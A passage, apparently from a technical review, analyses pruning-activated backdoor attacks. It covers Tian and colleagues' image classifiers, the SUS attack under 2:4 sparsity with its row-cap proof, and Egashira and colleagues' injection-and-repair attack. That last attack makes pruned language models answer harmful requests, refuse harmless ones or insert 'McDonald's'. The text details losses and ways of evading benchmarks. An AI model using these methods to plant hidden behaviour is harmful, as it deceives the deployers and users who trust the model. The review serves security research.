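The method also works outside this set-up. When Guo and colleagues retrained it for 2:4 sparsity on ten networks, its success rate averaged 99.4%, but this fell to 67.9% when the pruning tool reordered the weights first.

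### When the attacker does not know the rate

An attacker can sometimes work out the overall rate. Tian and colleagues give the example of a user who has to fit the classifier into the secure memory of an Intel processor, which has a known limit of 128 megabytes. More often the attacker can only guess a plausible range.

The attack often works less well when a classifier trained for one pruning rate is pruned at another. Tian and colleagues pruned classifiers they had trained for a rate of 0.3 at rates up to 0.7. In many cases, the attack success rate dropped quickly as the pruning rate moved away from 0.3.

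The language-model attack avoids this problem by keeping its repair weights far below any threshold a user is likely to choose. Joint training at one rate provides no such margin, because any filter missing from the pruned copy can help suppress the backdoor, even one just below the threshold. At a lower rate, some of these filters remain and still suppress it. A higher rate also removes filters that the copy had kept, and the backdoor may depend on them. This explanation fits the results, but the paper does not test it.

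The remedy is to train several pruned copies at once. With n copies f̂₁ to f̂ₙ, each pruned at a different rate, the loss for the pruned side becomes an average:

L_pruned = (1/n) · Σᵢ [(1 − γ)·ℓ(f̂ᵢ(x), y) + γ·ℓ(f̂ᵢ(x_tr), t)]

Tian and colleagues used three pruned copies of the classifier: one at the bottom of the expected range of pruning rates, one at the top, and one at a rate drawn at random from the range at every training step. The attacker also forecasts a range for each layer by pruning a clean classifier at both ends of the overall range and noting the two rates that the tool gives the layer. The tool sometimes prunes a layer less at the higher overall rate, so the attacker uses the smaller of the two rates as that layer's lower limit.

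With a target range of 0.3 to 0.5, the distilled attack succeeded on more than 89% of triggered pictures throughout the range in five of the six combinations. The exception was VGG-16 on GTSRB, which reached only 65% at a rate of 0.3. The same network trained for exactly 0.3 had reached 92.8%, so training for the whole range lowered its success rate there by about 28 points. Success also stayed fairly high somewhat outside the range.

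According to the 2021 version, classifiers trained for a range of pruning rates were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 at low rates than those trained for 0.3 alone. They still labelled nearly 90% of ordinary pictures correctly over a wide range of rates, which would probably be enough for most deployers.

### When the user picks a different pruning method

All of these results assume that the attacker knows which tool the user runs and how it scores filters. Tian and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that there are only a few standard options, and that an attacker targeting a particular victim could study the victim's earlier applications. They also tested the attack when the attacker guesses the scoring method wrong.

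In the milder test, the user keeps the same auto-compress tool but scores filters by their ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) instead of their ℓ1 norm. The two norms rank a pair of filters differently only when one filter concentrates its weight in a few places and the other spreads it out. For example, a filter with weights (3, 0, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 3 and an ℓ2 norm of 3, while one with weights (1.5, 1.5, 1) has norms of 4 and about 2.3, so the ℓ1 rule would delete the first and the ℓ2 rule the second. Most attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time over the likely range of pruning rates, so the rankings evidently did not differ often enough to matter.

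From this evidence alone, the 2021 version concluded that the attack is effective even when the attacker and user choose different methods. That conclusion was too strong because the two rules are very similar. The journal version added a harder test with FPGM, which looks for redundant filters and ignores their size. FPGM computes the geometric median of a layer's filters, a kind of central point, and deletes the filters closest to it because the others can most easily replace them. The simulated user also pruned without the auto-compress tool, so the attacker's forecast of the layer rates was of little use.

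FPGM damaged the classifiers sooner. Their clean accuracy became unacceptable before pruning reached the rates the attacker had planned for, so a sensible user would have stopped earlier. At the rates such a user might accept, the distilled attack trained for a range of pruning rates still succeeded more than 70% of the time in four of the six combinations of network and dataset: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and all three networks on GTSRB. In two of these, it succeeded more than 95% of the time. The standard version did worse, and the paper highlights only VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on GTSRB, where it succeeded more than 50% of the time. Random guessing would pick the target class 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB.

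Surprisingly, the attack still works to some extent when the attacker has predicted both the scoring rule and the layer rates wrongly. Filters with small weights may also tend to lie near the centre of their layer, in which case FPGM would delete many of the same ones. Tian and colleagues do not investigate this. They conclude, more cautiously than in 2021, that a highly effective attack still requires knowledge of the user's method, and that a rare method would probably defeat it. All three methods they tried remove whole filters, so their results don't show whether the attack would work against a user who deletes individual weights.

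### When the user retrains

The other large assumption is that the user never trains the classifier further. Tian and colleagues argue that a user often cannot fine-tune it, because the producer has kept the training data private and released only a small sample for validation. Auto-compress tools, however, often fine-tune the network during pruning, which lets them remove more of it. Tian and colleagues therefore had to choose from two tools that the NNI project had adapted to work without fine-tuning.

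This is plausible for some users, but the choice of filter pruning makes it less so. Structured pruning lowers accuracy more than unstructured pruning does, so the users this attack targets have more reason to retrain. At a pruning rate of 0.3, most of the classifiers lost so little accuracy that a user might not bother to retrain. Someone who wanted a much smaller network probably would, and even a small sample of pictures allows some fine-tuning.

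The paper does not test whether retraining would remove the backdoor. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone left some ordinary backdoors largely intact. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned pruned classifiers, but only those from their own attack.

Tian and colleagues also assume that the user does not modify the classifier before pruning it, but people often download image models to train them further on their own pictures. This training could disturb the balance between the filters that carry the backdoor and those that suppress it, so the backdoor might fail after pruning or become active before it. The journal version lists this as a limitation and leaves attacks that survive such changes to future work.

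## Guaranteeing the outcome under 2:4 sparsity

In Tian and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to guess how heavily the user will prune each layer. 2:4 sparsity removes most of this guesswork because every pruned layer loses half of its weights. Guo and colleagues posted an attack on this pattern, called Silent Until Sparse (SUS), in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. One version comes with a proof that the user's pruning tool will delete exactly the weights the attacker wants deleted.

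### Why the mask is easy to predict

*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs use the 2:4 pattern. The GPU stores only the two kept weights in each group of four, with a 2-bit code for each one's position, so four 16-bit weights take up 36 bits instead of 64. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that during multiplication the GPU uses these positions to select the matching inputs and skips the rest. This can double the speed of the arithmetic. AMD's GPUs support the same pattern from the MI300 series onwards. In *Unlocking Sparse Acceleration on AMD GPUs with hipSPARSELt*, Huang and Liao (2026) measured a speedup of about 1.3 times on AMD's hardware.

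The simplest form of 2:4 pruning deletes the two weights smallest in magnitude from every group of four, in a single step. Mishra and colleagues found that magnitude was a good enough criterion. The rule needs no calibration data and its sparsity level is fixed, so anyone who has the weights can work out the mask in advance. If the earlier four-weight unit, (1.0, 0.6, −0.5, −0.4), were one such group, 2:4 pruning would delete its two repair weights no matter who ran it.

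NVIDIA's recommended workflow then repeats the whole training run with the mask held fixed, to recover the lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues instead assume that the user prunes the classifier and at most fine-tunes it on a small clean set. This fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor in their tests.

### How reordering the columns changes the mask

If a group of four contains three large weights, 2:4 pruning must delete one of them, while the next group may keep two tiny ones. Pool and Yu, in *Channel Permutations for N:M Sparsity*, reduce the magnitude lost this way by reordering the columns of the weight matrix before pruning. In their example, a 2×8 matrix keeps a total magnitude of 44.5 in its original order and 58.6 after reordering.

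Reordering does not change what the unpruned network computes, as long as the layer's inputs are reordered in the same way. The tool does this by reordering the previous layer's rows, so the finished network runs no slower.

Users of small networks have the most reason to use reordering. When Pool and Yu pruned and retrained MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed to use few weights, it lost 2.0 points of accuracy without reordering and none with it. ResNet-50, a larger network, lost no accuracy in either case.

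Reordering the columns makes the mask uncertain again for the attacker because it groups different weights together. A repair weight that was among the two smallest in its old group may be among the two largest in its new one. The attacker also cannot easily predict the new order. A layer with 32 columns has nearly 60 quintillion distinct groupings, so the tool searches for a good one by trial and error, partly by swapping random pairs of columns.

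### Training the pruned classifier first

SUS uses the same four error terms as Tian and colleagues' joint training, but it handles the pruned and unpruned classifiers one after the other.

The attacker starts by fixing a 2:4 mask, computed from the network's initial weights, and trains only the weights that the mask keeps. In the notation used earlier, this phase minimises

L_b = ℓ(f̂(x), y) + ℓ(f̂(x_tr), t)

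averaged over the training pictures. The result is a pruned classifier with an ordinary backdoor. At this point the unpruned classifier may well respond to the trigger too.

The attacker then freezes the kept weights and trains only the others, which become the repair weights. This phase minimises

L_h = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x_tr), y)

so that the unpruned classifier labels both clean and triggered pictures correctly. The repair weights have no effect on the pruned classifier, so hiding the backdoor cannot damage it. In joint training, by contrast, the two classifiers pull on the same kept weights.

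The repair weights must also stay small enough for the user's tool to delete them, so the hiding phase requires that pruning the finished weights gives back the original mask. If the masks match, the user's pruned classifier has the same weights as the one from the first phase, so the attacker can measure how well its backdoor works before publishing.

### Two caps on the repair weights

Guo and colleagues enforce this requirement by capping the size of the repair weights, and they offer two versions of the cap.

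SUS-F, where F stands for "four", caps each repair weight's magnitude at that of the smallest kept weight in its group of four. This guarantees the mask only if the user doesn't reorder the columns.

SUS-R (R for "row") requires every repair weight to be no larger than the median magnitude of its whole row. Half of the row's weights are repair weights, so none can exceed any kept weight in the row.

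A row of eight weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose a clean input activates the first two columns and a triggered input activates the other six, each with a value of 1. As before, the attacker wants the unit to fire on the triggered input only after pruning. The kept weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in both versions.

| | Cap within each group (SUS-F) | Cap across the row (SUS-R) |
| --- | --- | --- |
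| First group | 0.9, 0.8, −0.7, −0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, −0.3 |
| Second group | 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, −0.3 |
| Magnitude kept in the original order | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Most that any order can keep | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Triggered output, unpruned | −0.6, silent | −0.3, silent |
| Triggered output after 2:4 pruning | 0.9, fires | 0.9, fires |
| Triggered output after reordering and 2:4 pruning | −1.3, silent | 0.9, fires |

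In the SUS-F row, −0.7 and −0.6 are the smallest weights in their group but larger in magnitude than both kept weights in the other group. A search for the best order can group 0.5 and 0.4 with 0.9 and 0.8, and the four repair weights together. Pruning then deletes 0.5 and 0.4 and keeps −0.7 and −0.6, so the backdoor disappears. In the SUS-R row, the same move would lower the magnitude kept from 2.6 to 2.3, so the search would reject it.

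### Why reordering cannot change the mask under the row cap

The proof for SUS-R takes three steps.

1. Whatever the column order, 2:4 pruning keeps half of the weights in each row. The total magnitude it keeps in a row can therefore never exceed the sum of the largest half of that row.
2. Under the row cap, no repair weight is larger than any kept weight in its row. The kept weights are therefore already the largest half, and the original order reaches the maximum in every row at once.
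3. The search looks for the order that keeps the most magnitude. No order can beat the original, so the search has no reason to change it.

Several orders may tie for the maximum, and the search might return one of the others. The attack still works, because every order that reaches the maximum keeps the largest half of each row and therefore the same weights. The exception is an exact tie between a repair weight and a kept weight, where the tool could keep either.

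The proof also assumes that the search finds the maximum, which a trial-and-error search normally cannot guarantee. On random matrices with 64 rows and 128 columns, Pool and Yu's recommended settings closed only about 48% of the gap between the original order and the theoretical maximum. Under the row cap, however, the original order already reaches the maximum. Their search starts from that order, and they show that its random swaps never leave it with a worse result than it had already reached, so it also ends at the maximum.

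The proof concerns only the mask. How often the backdoor works depends on the first phase of training, and only experiments can measure that.

### Results on ten image classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on ten networks. The smallest was a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Eight were standard image networks trained on CIFAR-10, two each from the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and Wide ResNet families. The last was ViT-B/16 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the design that language models also use. The triggers were a white patch, a faint overlay of Hello Kitty and a random patch. The researchers pruned the networks with NVIDIA's Apex library, with and without reordering.

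They also trained the same ten networks with Tian and colleagues' joint method, adapted to 2:4 sparsity. The table gives averages in percent.

| | Joint training | SUS-F | SUS-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, unpruned | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| ASR, unpruned | 1.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Clean accuracy, 2:4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| ASR, 2:4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Clean accuracy, 2:4 with reordering | 91.1 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
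| ASR, 2:4 with reordering | 67.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 |

Without reordering, joint training works almost as well as SUS and hides the backdoor better in the unpruned classifier. SUS is the stronger attack only when the user reorders the columns. In that case, joint training still succeeded on about 92% of triggered pictures for the digit network and ViT-B/16, but on only 36% for DenseNet-121 and 30% for the larger Wide ResNet.

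Reordering did not change SUS-R's results on any network, as expected from the proof. SUS-F has no such guarantee, but reordering reduced its success rate on only one network, the small digit classifier, from 100% to 94.6%. The rate stayed above 99% on the other nine. An attacker using the weaker cap would therefore have lost very little in these tests.

Oddly, most SUS classifiers become more accurate when half their weights are deleted. All eight CIFAR-10 networks improved, by 0.6 to 1.5 points with SUS-F and by 0.8 to 1.9 points with SUS-R. This is probably because the attacker optimises the pruned classifier first and then adds repair weights that slightly disturb it. A user who prunes without retraining normally expects accuracy to fall, so a rise might look suspicious, although a rise of about a point is easy to overlook. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this.

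The main experiments prune the convolutional layers as well as the fully connected ones (layers in which every output depends on every input). PyTorch's 2:4 tool prunes only fully connected layers, so it would leave repair weights in other layers intact. To attack users of that tool, Guo and colleagues confined the repair weights to the fully connected layers. Most of the image networks have just one of these, at the end, which leaves little room to hide a backdoor, so they replaced it with three. After PyTorch pruning, both versions succeeded on at least 99.7% of triggered pictures. But anyone comparing the published model with a standard ResNet could see the extra layers.

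### What the stricter cap costs

The row cap leaves less room to suppress the backdoor than the group cap does. In the eight-weight example, the group cap allows two repair weights of up to 0.8 in the first group and two of up to 0.4 in the second, for a total of 2.4. The row cap limits all four to 0.4, for a total of 1.6.

The problem is worse in real rows, which are much longer, because a single tiny kept weight lowers the limit for every repair weight in its row. If the 0.4 in the example shrank to 0.05, the four repair weights could cancel at most 0.2 between them. SUS-R therefore also sets a minimum size for the kept weights during the first phase. This allows larger repair weights but restricts the training of the pruned classifier, which may be why SUS-R's pruned classifiers are half a point less accurate on average than SUS-F's.

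The stricter cap in SUS-R usually had little effect on how well the backdoor was hidden before pruning. The unpruned SUS-R classifier responded to the trigger more often than the SUS-F one on eight of the ten networks, mostly by a percentage point or two. The gap was larger on the digit network, where the success rate before pruning was 9.5% with SUS-R and 0.3% with SUS-F. A tester who happened to try the right trigger might notice a 9.5% success rate. On the two Wide ResNets, SUS-F had the higher rates, at 9.2% and 7.3% compared with 2.5% and 2.0% for SUS-R.

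### Measuring how far the mask moves

To check the guarantee directly, one would compare the masks with and without reordering, position by position. NVIDIA's library does not provide the reordered mask, so Guo and colleagues use an indirect measure, which they call mask similarity. For each layer, it is

μ = (total magnitude kept in the original order) / (total magnitude kept after reordering)

and they average this over the layers. It cannot exceed 1 if the search has done its job. A value of 1 means that reordering saved no additional magnitude. In the eight-weight example, it is 2.6/3.0, or about 0.87, for SUS-F and exactly 1 for SUS-R.

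The measured values were 1.00 for SUS-R on all ten networks and 0.97 or 0.98 for joint training. SUS-F scored 1.00 on every network except the digit network, where it scored 0.96. Guo and colleagues attribute SUS-F's high values to the typically small size of the weights selected for pruning. That explanation is probably incomplete, since 2:4 pruning also deletes the smallest weights in each group of a jointly trained network, and reordering did preserve some weight magnitude there.

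They also write that lower similarity consistently goes with a weaker attack, but the figures only partly support this. Every network with a value of 1.00 kept its backdoor, but below that the measure does not predict success. The attack with the lowest value, 0.96, still worked on 94.6% of triggered pictures, while joint training on DenseNet-121 had a value of 0.98 and worked on 35.8%. The measure adds up magnitudes, so swapping one weight for another of similar size barely changes it, even if one carries the backdoor and the other suppresses it.

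### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies when users choose the mask by magnitude, but the 2:4 format does not require this. The GPU only needs two zeros in each group of four weights, however the user picked them. NVIDIA's Model Optimizer, for example, can make a 2:4 mask either by magnitude or with SparseGPT.

The backdoor can fail under Wanda even in the row-capped example. Suppose the last two input features have a norm of 2 on the calibration data and the others have a norm of 1. The scores in the second group are then 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so Wanda removes the two weights meant to survive and leaves both repair weights. The triggered output becomes −0.6, and the unit stays inactive. Even if SparseGPT produced the attacker's mask, it would also adjust the surviving weights, which would change the classifier that the attacker had trained.

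Some tools prune by magnitude but do not meet the proof's assumptions. AMD's *hipSPARSELt features for the Instinct MI300 series* lists an option that jointly selects eight weights to delete from each block of four rows and four columns. The row cap compares weights only within a row, so the proof does not apply when the selection also depends on neighbouring rows.

Newer ways of reordering columns can also fall outside the guarantee. *PermLLM* (Zou, Yin et al., 2025) learns the column order for a language model instead of searching for the one that keeps the most magnitude, because magnitude often doesn't reflect how pruning affects performance. A learned order could easily put four of the weights the attacker meant to keep in one group, and pruning would then delete two of them.

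All the SUS experiments used image classifiers. Language models would be a less natural target at present, because 2:4 pruning harms them more. According to *SlideSparse*, a paper from Microsoft, it cuts the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, an open language model, from 54% to 15%. Milder patterns do less damage, and Guo and colleagues expect their attack to extend to patterns other than 2:4, though they note that these are little used because they lack hardware support. *SlideSparse* partly addresses this by splitting each group of weights into overlapping groups of four, which lets existing 2:4 hardware run patterns such as 6:8, where two of every eight weights are deleted. An attacker targeting 6:8 could use only a quarter of the weights for repair, instead of half, and nobody has yet tested whether that is enough to hide a backdoor.

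## Injecting and repairing behaviour in large language models

Egashira and colleagues posted their attack on language models in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers far more of what users might do than SUS does, but lacks a guarantee like the one SUS offers under 2:4 sparsity. A single published model is meant to misbehave whether the user prunes with magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT, and at several sparsities. The attacker alters a finished open model that already answers questions well instead of training a network from scratch.

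### Scoring, injection and repair

The attacker first runs calibration text through the original model and computes a Wanda score for every weight. The attacker then selects high-scoring weights as the injected weights and a few of the lowest-scoring ones as the repair weights. The same scores work for all three pruning methods because a weight with a very low Wanda score usually ranks low under the other two.

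The attacker then fine-tunes the model to misbehave, changing only the injected weights. If f₀ is the original model and f the attacked one, this step minimises

L_inject = ℓ(f(x), b) + λ·KL(f₀(z), f(z))

Here x is a prompt, b is the answer the attacker wants, and z is an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the attack. The first term is the cross-entropy used in the image attacks, which is large when the model is unlikely to produce b. The second term penalises side effects. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

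KL(p, q) = Σ p·ln(p/q)

The sum runs over every token that could come next. Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the attacked model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.03. If it gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.17. The penalty is therefore small for slight drifts but large for changes that would alter the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

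For the repair, the attacker freezes everything except the repair weights and minimises

L_repair = ℓ(f(x), g) + λ·KL(f₀(z), f(z))

where g is the answer a well-behaved model would give. If x is a harmful request, b complies with it and g refuses.

SUS works in the same order, but its first phase trains the pruned classifier itself. Egashira and colleagues never train a pruned copy, and they train the injected weights with all the low-scoring weights still in place. A user who prunes to 50% sparsity removes the repair weights and many others. The injected behaviour usually survives this, presumably for the same reason that pruned models keep most of their other abilities.

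Egashira and colleagues keep the repair set very small so that pruning removes nearly all of it, even if the user's mask differs from the predicted one. The disadvantage is that a few minor weights have to undo a behaviour that a large part of the network has learned.

### Models, behaviours and pruning settings

The five models were Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma-2-9B from Google and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, all in versions trained to follow instructions. Egashira and colleagues attacked each three times, once for each behaviour.

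To test for harmful answers, they used 300 harmful requests and the five-point grading described earlier. To test for unwanted refusals, they asked 1,500 questions from Dolly, a public collection of everyday questions and tasks, and had GPT-4.1-mini count only the refusals that gave a reason. To test for the inserted word, "McDonald's", they again used 1,500 Dolly questions and counted the answers that contained it.

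They pruned every attacked model in seven ways, using Wanda and SparseGPT at 20%, 50% and 2:4 sparsity, and magnitude pruning at 20%. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it damages ordinary models, lowering the average score on five benchmarks from 71.2 to 24.6 for Qwen2.5 and from 67.3 to 22.5 for Llama-3.1.

The reason for excluding 50% magnitude pruning does not hold equally well for all five models. Under that setting, Gemma-2 still averaged 56.6, Mistral 42.6 and OLMo-2 40.7, each higher than the same model's average under either of the 2:4 settings that the experiments include. Llama-3.1 averaged 22.1 under Wanda with 2:4 sparsity, slightly lower than under 50% magnitude pruning. The attack therefore remains untested under 50% magnitude pruning on the three models that tolerate it, while some of the reported success rates come from pruned models that few people would deploy.

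### Answering harmful requests

Under the paper's criterion, an attack succeeds if misbehaviour clearly rises after pruning. A stricter test compares the attacked model with the original model pruned in the same way, since pruning alone makes some models answer harmful requests more often. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the original model's rate in brackets.

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
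| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.3 (7.7) | 2.0 (7.3) | 3.0 (3.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 6.7 (43.7) |
| Magnitude 20% | 95.7 (8.0) | 92.3 (9.0) | 94.3 (2.7) | 89.3 (0.0) | 93.7 (44.3) |
| Wanda 20% | 93.0 (9.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 91.7 (2.3) | 87.3 (0.0) | 96.3 (43.3) |
| Wanda 50% | 93.0 (22.0) | 92.3 (16.3) | 80.7 (3.7) | 91.0 (1.7) | 91.7 (53.3) |
| Wanda 2:4 | 76.7 (29.0) | 63.7 (29.3) | 75.3 (21.7) | 75.7 (6.0) | 79.7 (70.0) |
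| SparseGPT 20% | 78.7 (9.0) | 22.0 (6.0) | 92.7 (3.3) | 64.7 (0.0) | 59.7 (43.0) |
| SparseGPT 50% | 86.7 (17.3) | 36.0 (14.3) | 89.3 (5.0) | 80.3 (0.3) | 78.3 (54.7) |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 50.7 (25.0) | 19.3 (18.7) | 70.7 (17.0) | 30.3 (2.3) | 55.7 (62.3) |

Pruning Qwen2.5 with Wanda at 50% raises the attacked model from 9.3% to 93.0% and the original from 7.7% to 22.0%. Pruning alone therefore accounts for a rise of about 14 points, and the pruned attacked model is 71 points above the pruned original.

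In 34 of the 35 pruned cases, the attacked model gave more harmful answers than the original did under the same pruning, usually by a wide margin. The exception is Mistral under SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity, where the attacked model gave fewer. The attack on Llama-3.1 barely succeeded under the same setting, with 58 harmful answers (19.3%) against the original's 56 (18.7%).

Mistral is unusual because the original model gave harmful answers to 43.7% of the requests even before pruning. The attacked version gave them to only 6.7%, presumably because the repair step trained it to refuse more reliably. Llama-3.1 shows a smaller drop, from 7.3% to 2.0%. Egashira and colleagues point out that such a model may attract users because it looks safer than the original.

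The paper's abstract gives 95.7% as the highest success rate for harmful answers. Qwen2.5 reached this rate under 20% magnitude pruning, but the rate is the highest only among the three models in the paper's main table. Mistral reached 96.3% under Wanda pruning at 20%. The Qwen2.5 result is more impressive, however, because the original Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to only 8.0% of requests under the same pruning.

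SparseGPT weakens the attack most on Llama-3.1, where it reaches no more than 36% in any of the three settings. SparseGPT's corrections are meant to preserve each layer's original output, including the effect of the repair. This would explain why the attack is generally weaker with SparseGPT than with Wanda, but not why it weakens so much more on Llama-3.1 than on OLMo-2.

### Refusing harmless questions and naming a brand

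The other two behaviours give a cleaner comparison because ordinary models rarely show them. Across the seven settings, the original models refused at most 8.7% of the harmless questions and mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of their answers. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five attacked models, in percent.

| Pruning | Refusing harmless questions | Inserting "McDonald's" |
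| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5–2.1 | 0.1–1.1 |
| Magnitude 20% | 92.7–97.0 | 61.5–94.3 |
| Wanda 20% | 91.1–95.2 | 27.3–75.5 |
| Wanda 50% | 95.5–98.4 | 96.6–99.5 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 63.2–98.8 | 62.5–96.1 |
| SparseGPT 20% | 25.1–78.8 | 1.7–24.9 |
| SparseGPT 50% | 44.6–98.7 | 9.4–62.1 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 18.7–57.7 | 4.7–34.7 |

The abstract reports peak rates of 98.7% for refusals, from OLMo-2 pruned with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, and 99.5% for the inserted word, from Qwen2.5 pruned with Wanda at 50%. Gemma-2's refusal rate was slightly higher than the abstract's peak, at 98.8% under Wanda with 2:4 sparsity.

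Word insertion is the least reliable of the three attacks under SparseGPT. Llama-3.1 reached only 4.7% with 2:4 sparsity. The lowest figure was Mistral's 1.7% at 20% sparsity, up from 0.6% before pruning, so the backdoor barely activated there.

The importance of a low success rate depends on the behaviour, though. The pruned Llama mentions McDonald's in 4.7% of its answers to unrelated questions (about 70 of 1,500), while the original almost never does. Someone who wanted covert advertising might prefer this to a mention in every reply, but making a model refuse 4.7% of harmless questions would achieve very little.

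### Benchmark scores before and after pruning

For the attack to work, people first have to download the model, so it has to do well on the usual tests. Egashira and colleagues used five: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions, HellaSwag for common sense, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics. The averages before pruning were:

| Model | Original | Harmful answers | Refusals | Inserted word |
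| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.3 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.8 | 54.5 |

The largest loss in average score is 3.7 points, for Mistral with the inserted word, and several attacked models score higher than their originals. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the attack causes no significant degradation. That is fair for the averages, but there is one large loss on a single benchmark, GSM8K, where the Qwen2.5 model built to give harmful answers fell from 80.1 to 68.5. (The paper's summary table gives this model an average of 70.1 instead of 68.4, without explaining the difference.) A tester who compared this model with the original might wonder why its arithmetic had become worse, although fine-tuning for innocent reasons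 also causes losses like this.

A model could also pass a safety test by refusing everything, so Egashira and colleagues measured how often the harmful-answer models refused harmless questions before pruning. The rates ranged from 0.9% for Gemma-2 to 3.9% for Llama-3.1, low enough that few users would notice.

Benchmarks can miss the injected refusals after pruning. Under Wanda at 50%, the Qwen2.5 model built to refuse rejected 98.4% of harmless questions, yet it averaged 56.8 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for the original model pruned in the same way. Three of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice and only compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so it has no chance to write a refusal. A deployer who checked the pruned model only with these benchmarks would miss the refusals, even though a single conversation would reveal them. The effect was easier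 to detect in OLMo-2, whose refusing version scored 1.8 on HumanEval under the same pruning, against 20.7 for the original, possibly because it refused to write the programs.

### How many weights the repair needs

Egashira and colleagues varied the size of the repair set and found a different pattern for each behaviour.

For harmful answers, repairing the lowest-scoring 1% of the weights was generally enough to restore the original refusals, while repairing 10% noticeably reduced the success rate after pruning. For unwanted refusals, the unpruned model behaved normally only when the repair covered at least 5% of the weights. For the inserted word, repairing more weights reduced the behaviour both before and after pruning, so the attacker has to choose between hiding the behaviour well and keeping it strong.

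They suggest that the difference depends on what the model already knows. Its makers trained it to refuse harmful requests, so a few weights can restore that behaviour. Writing a useful answer is more complicated than refusing, so undoing the refusals takes more weights. The original model does not tend to mention McDonald's, so it may learn the word only superficially and lose it easily. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

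The attacker freezes the injected weights before the repair begins. If pruning then deleted every repair weight and changed nothing else, the size of the repair set should hardly affect the pruned model. The drop after pruning therefore indicates that some of the repair must survive, either in the few repair weights that remain or in SparseGPT's corrections to other weights. These remnants would suppress a superficially learned word more easily than a behaviour the model has learned thoroughly.

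The number of injected weights mattered less, and the attack generally worked across the range tested. With the inserted word, injecting more weights increased mentions of McDonald's both before and after pruning.

### Larger and newer models

Egashira and colleagues repeated the attack on the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 without adjusting it for the larger models. The success rates, in percent, were:

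| Behaviour and pruning | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers, Wanda 50% | 93.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| Harmful answers, SparseGPT 50% | 86.7 | 85.0 | 41.0 |
| Harmful answers, SparseGPT 2:4 | 50.7 | 39.0 | 18.3 |
| Refusals, Wanda 50% | 98.4 | 93.3 | 99.5 |
| Refusals, SparseGPT 50% | 67.8 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Refusals, SparseGPT 2:4 | 40.9 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Inserted word, Wanda 50% | 99.5 | 91.8 | 97.9 |
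| Inserted word, SparseGPT 50% | 62.1 | 65.8 | 23.5 |
| Inserted word, SparseGPT 2:4 | 34.7 | 14.0 | 0.6 |

They conclude that the attack generalises to larger models, and it clearly does for Wanda at 50% and magnitude pruning. Before pruning, the 32B model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the requests. After pruning with Wanda at 50%, the attacked 32B model gave them to 90.7%, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

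The conclusion is too favourable for SparseGPT, where the attack was weaker on the 32B model than on the 7B one in eight of the nine combinations of behaviour and pruning setting. On the 32B model, the inserted word almost disappeared under SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity. It also weakened under Wanda with 2:4 sparsity, from 81.9% on the 7B model to 30.0% on the 32B one. Egashira and colleagues note that tuning the attack for larger models might improve it. It is hard to tell from three sizes of a single model family whether size itself is the obstacle.

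All these models date from 2023 and 2024. They are dense, meaning they use every weight for every token, unlike the mixture-of-experts models that have since become common. There appears to be no independent replication, and no test on newer open models. The original team has published its code, so the experiments should not be difficult to repeat.

### Ordinary pruning also changes refusals

The bracketed figures in the table of harmful answers show how pruning affects models that nobody has attacked. Wanda at 20% changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 1.6 points. At 50%, it raised the rate by 14 points for Qwen2.5 and by 9 or 10 for Llama-3.1 and Mistral, but by less than 2 for the other two. With 2:4 sparsity, the increase was 6 to 26 points. So a user who finds that a heavily pruned model answers a fifth of harmful requests has no good reason to suspect sabotage.

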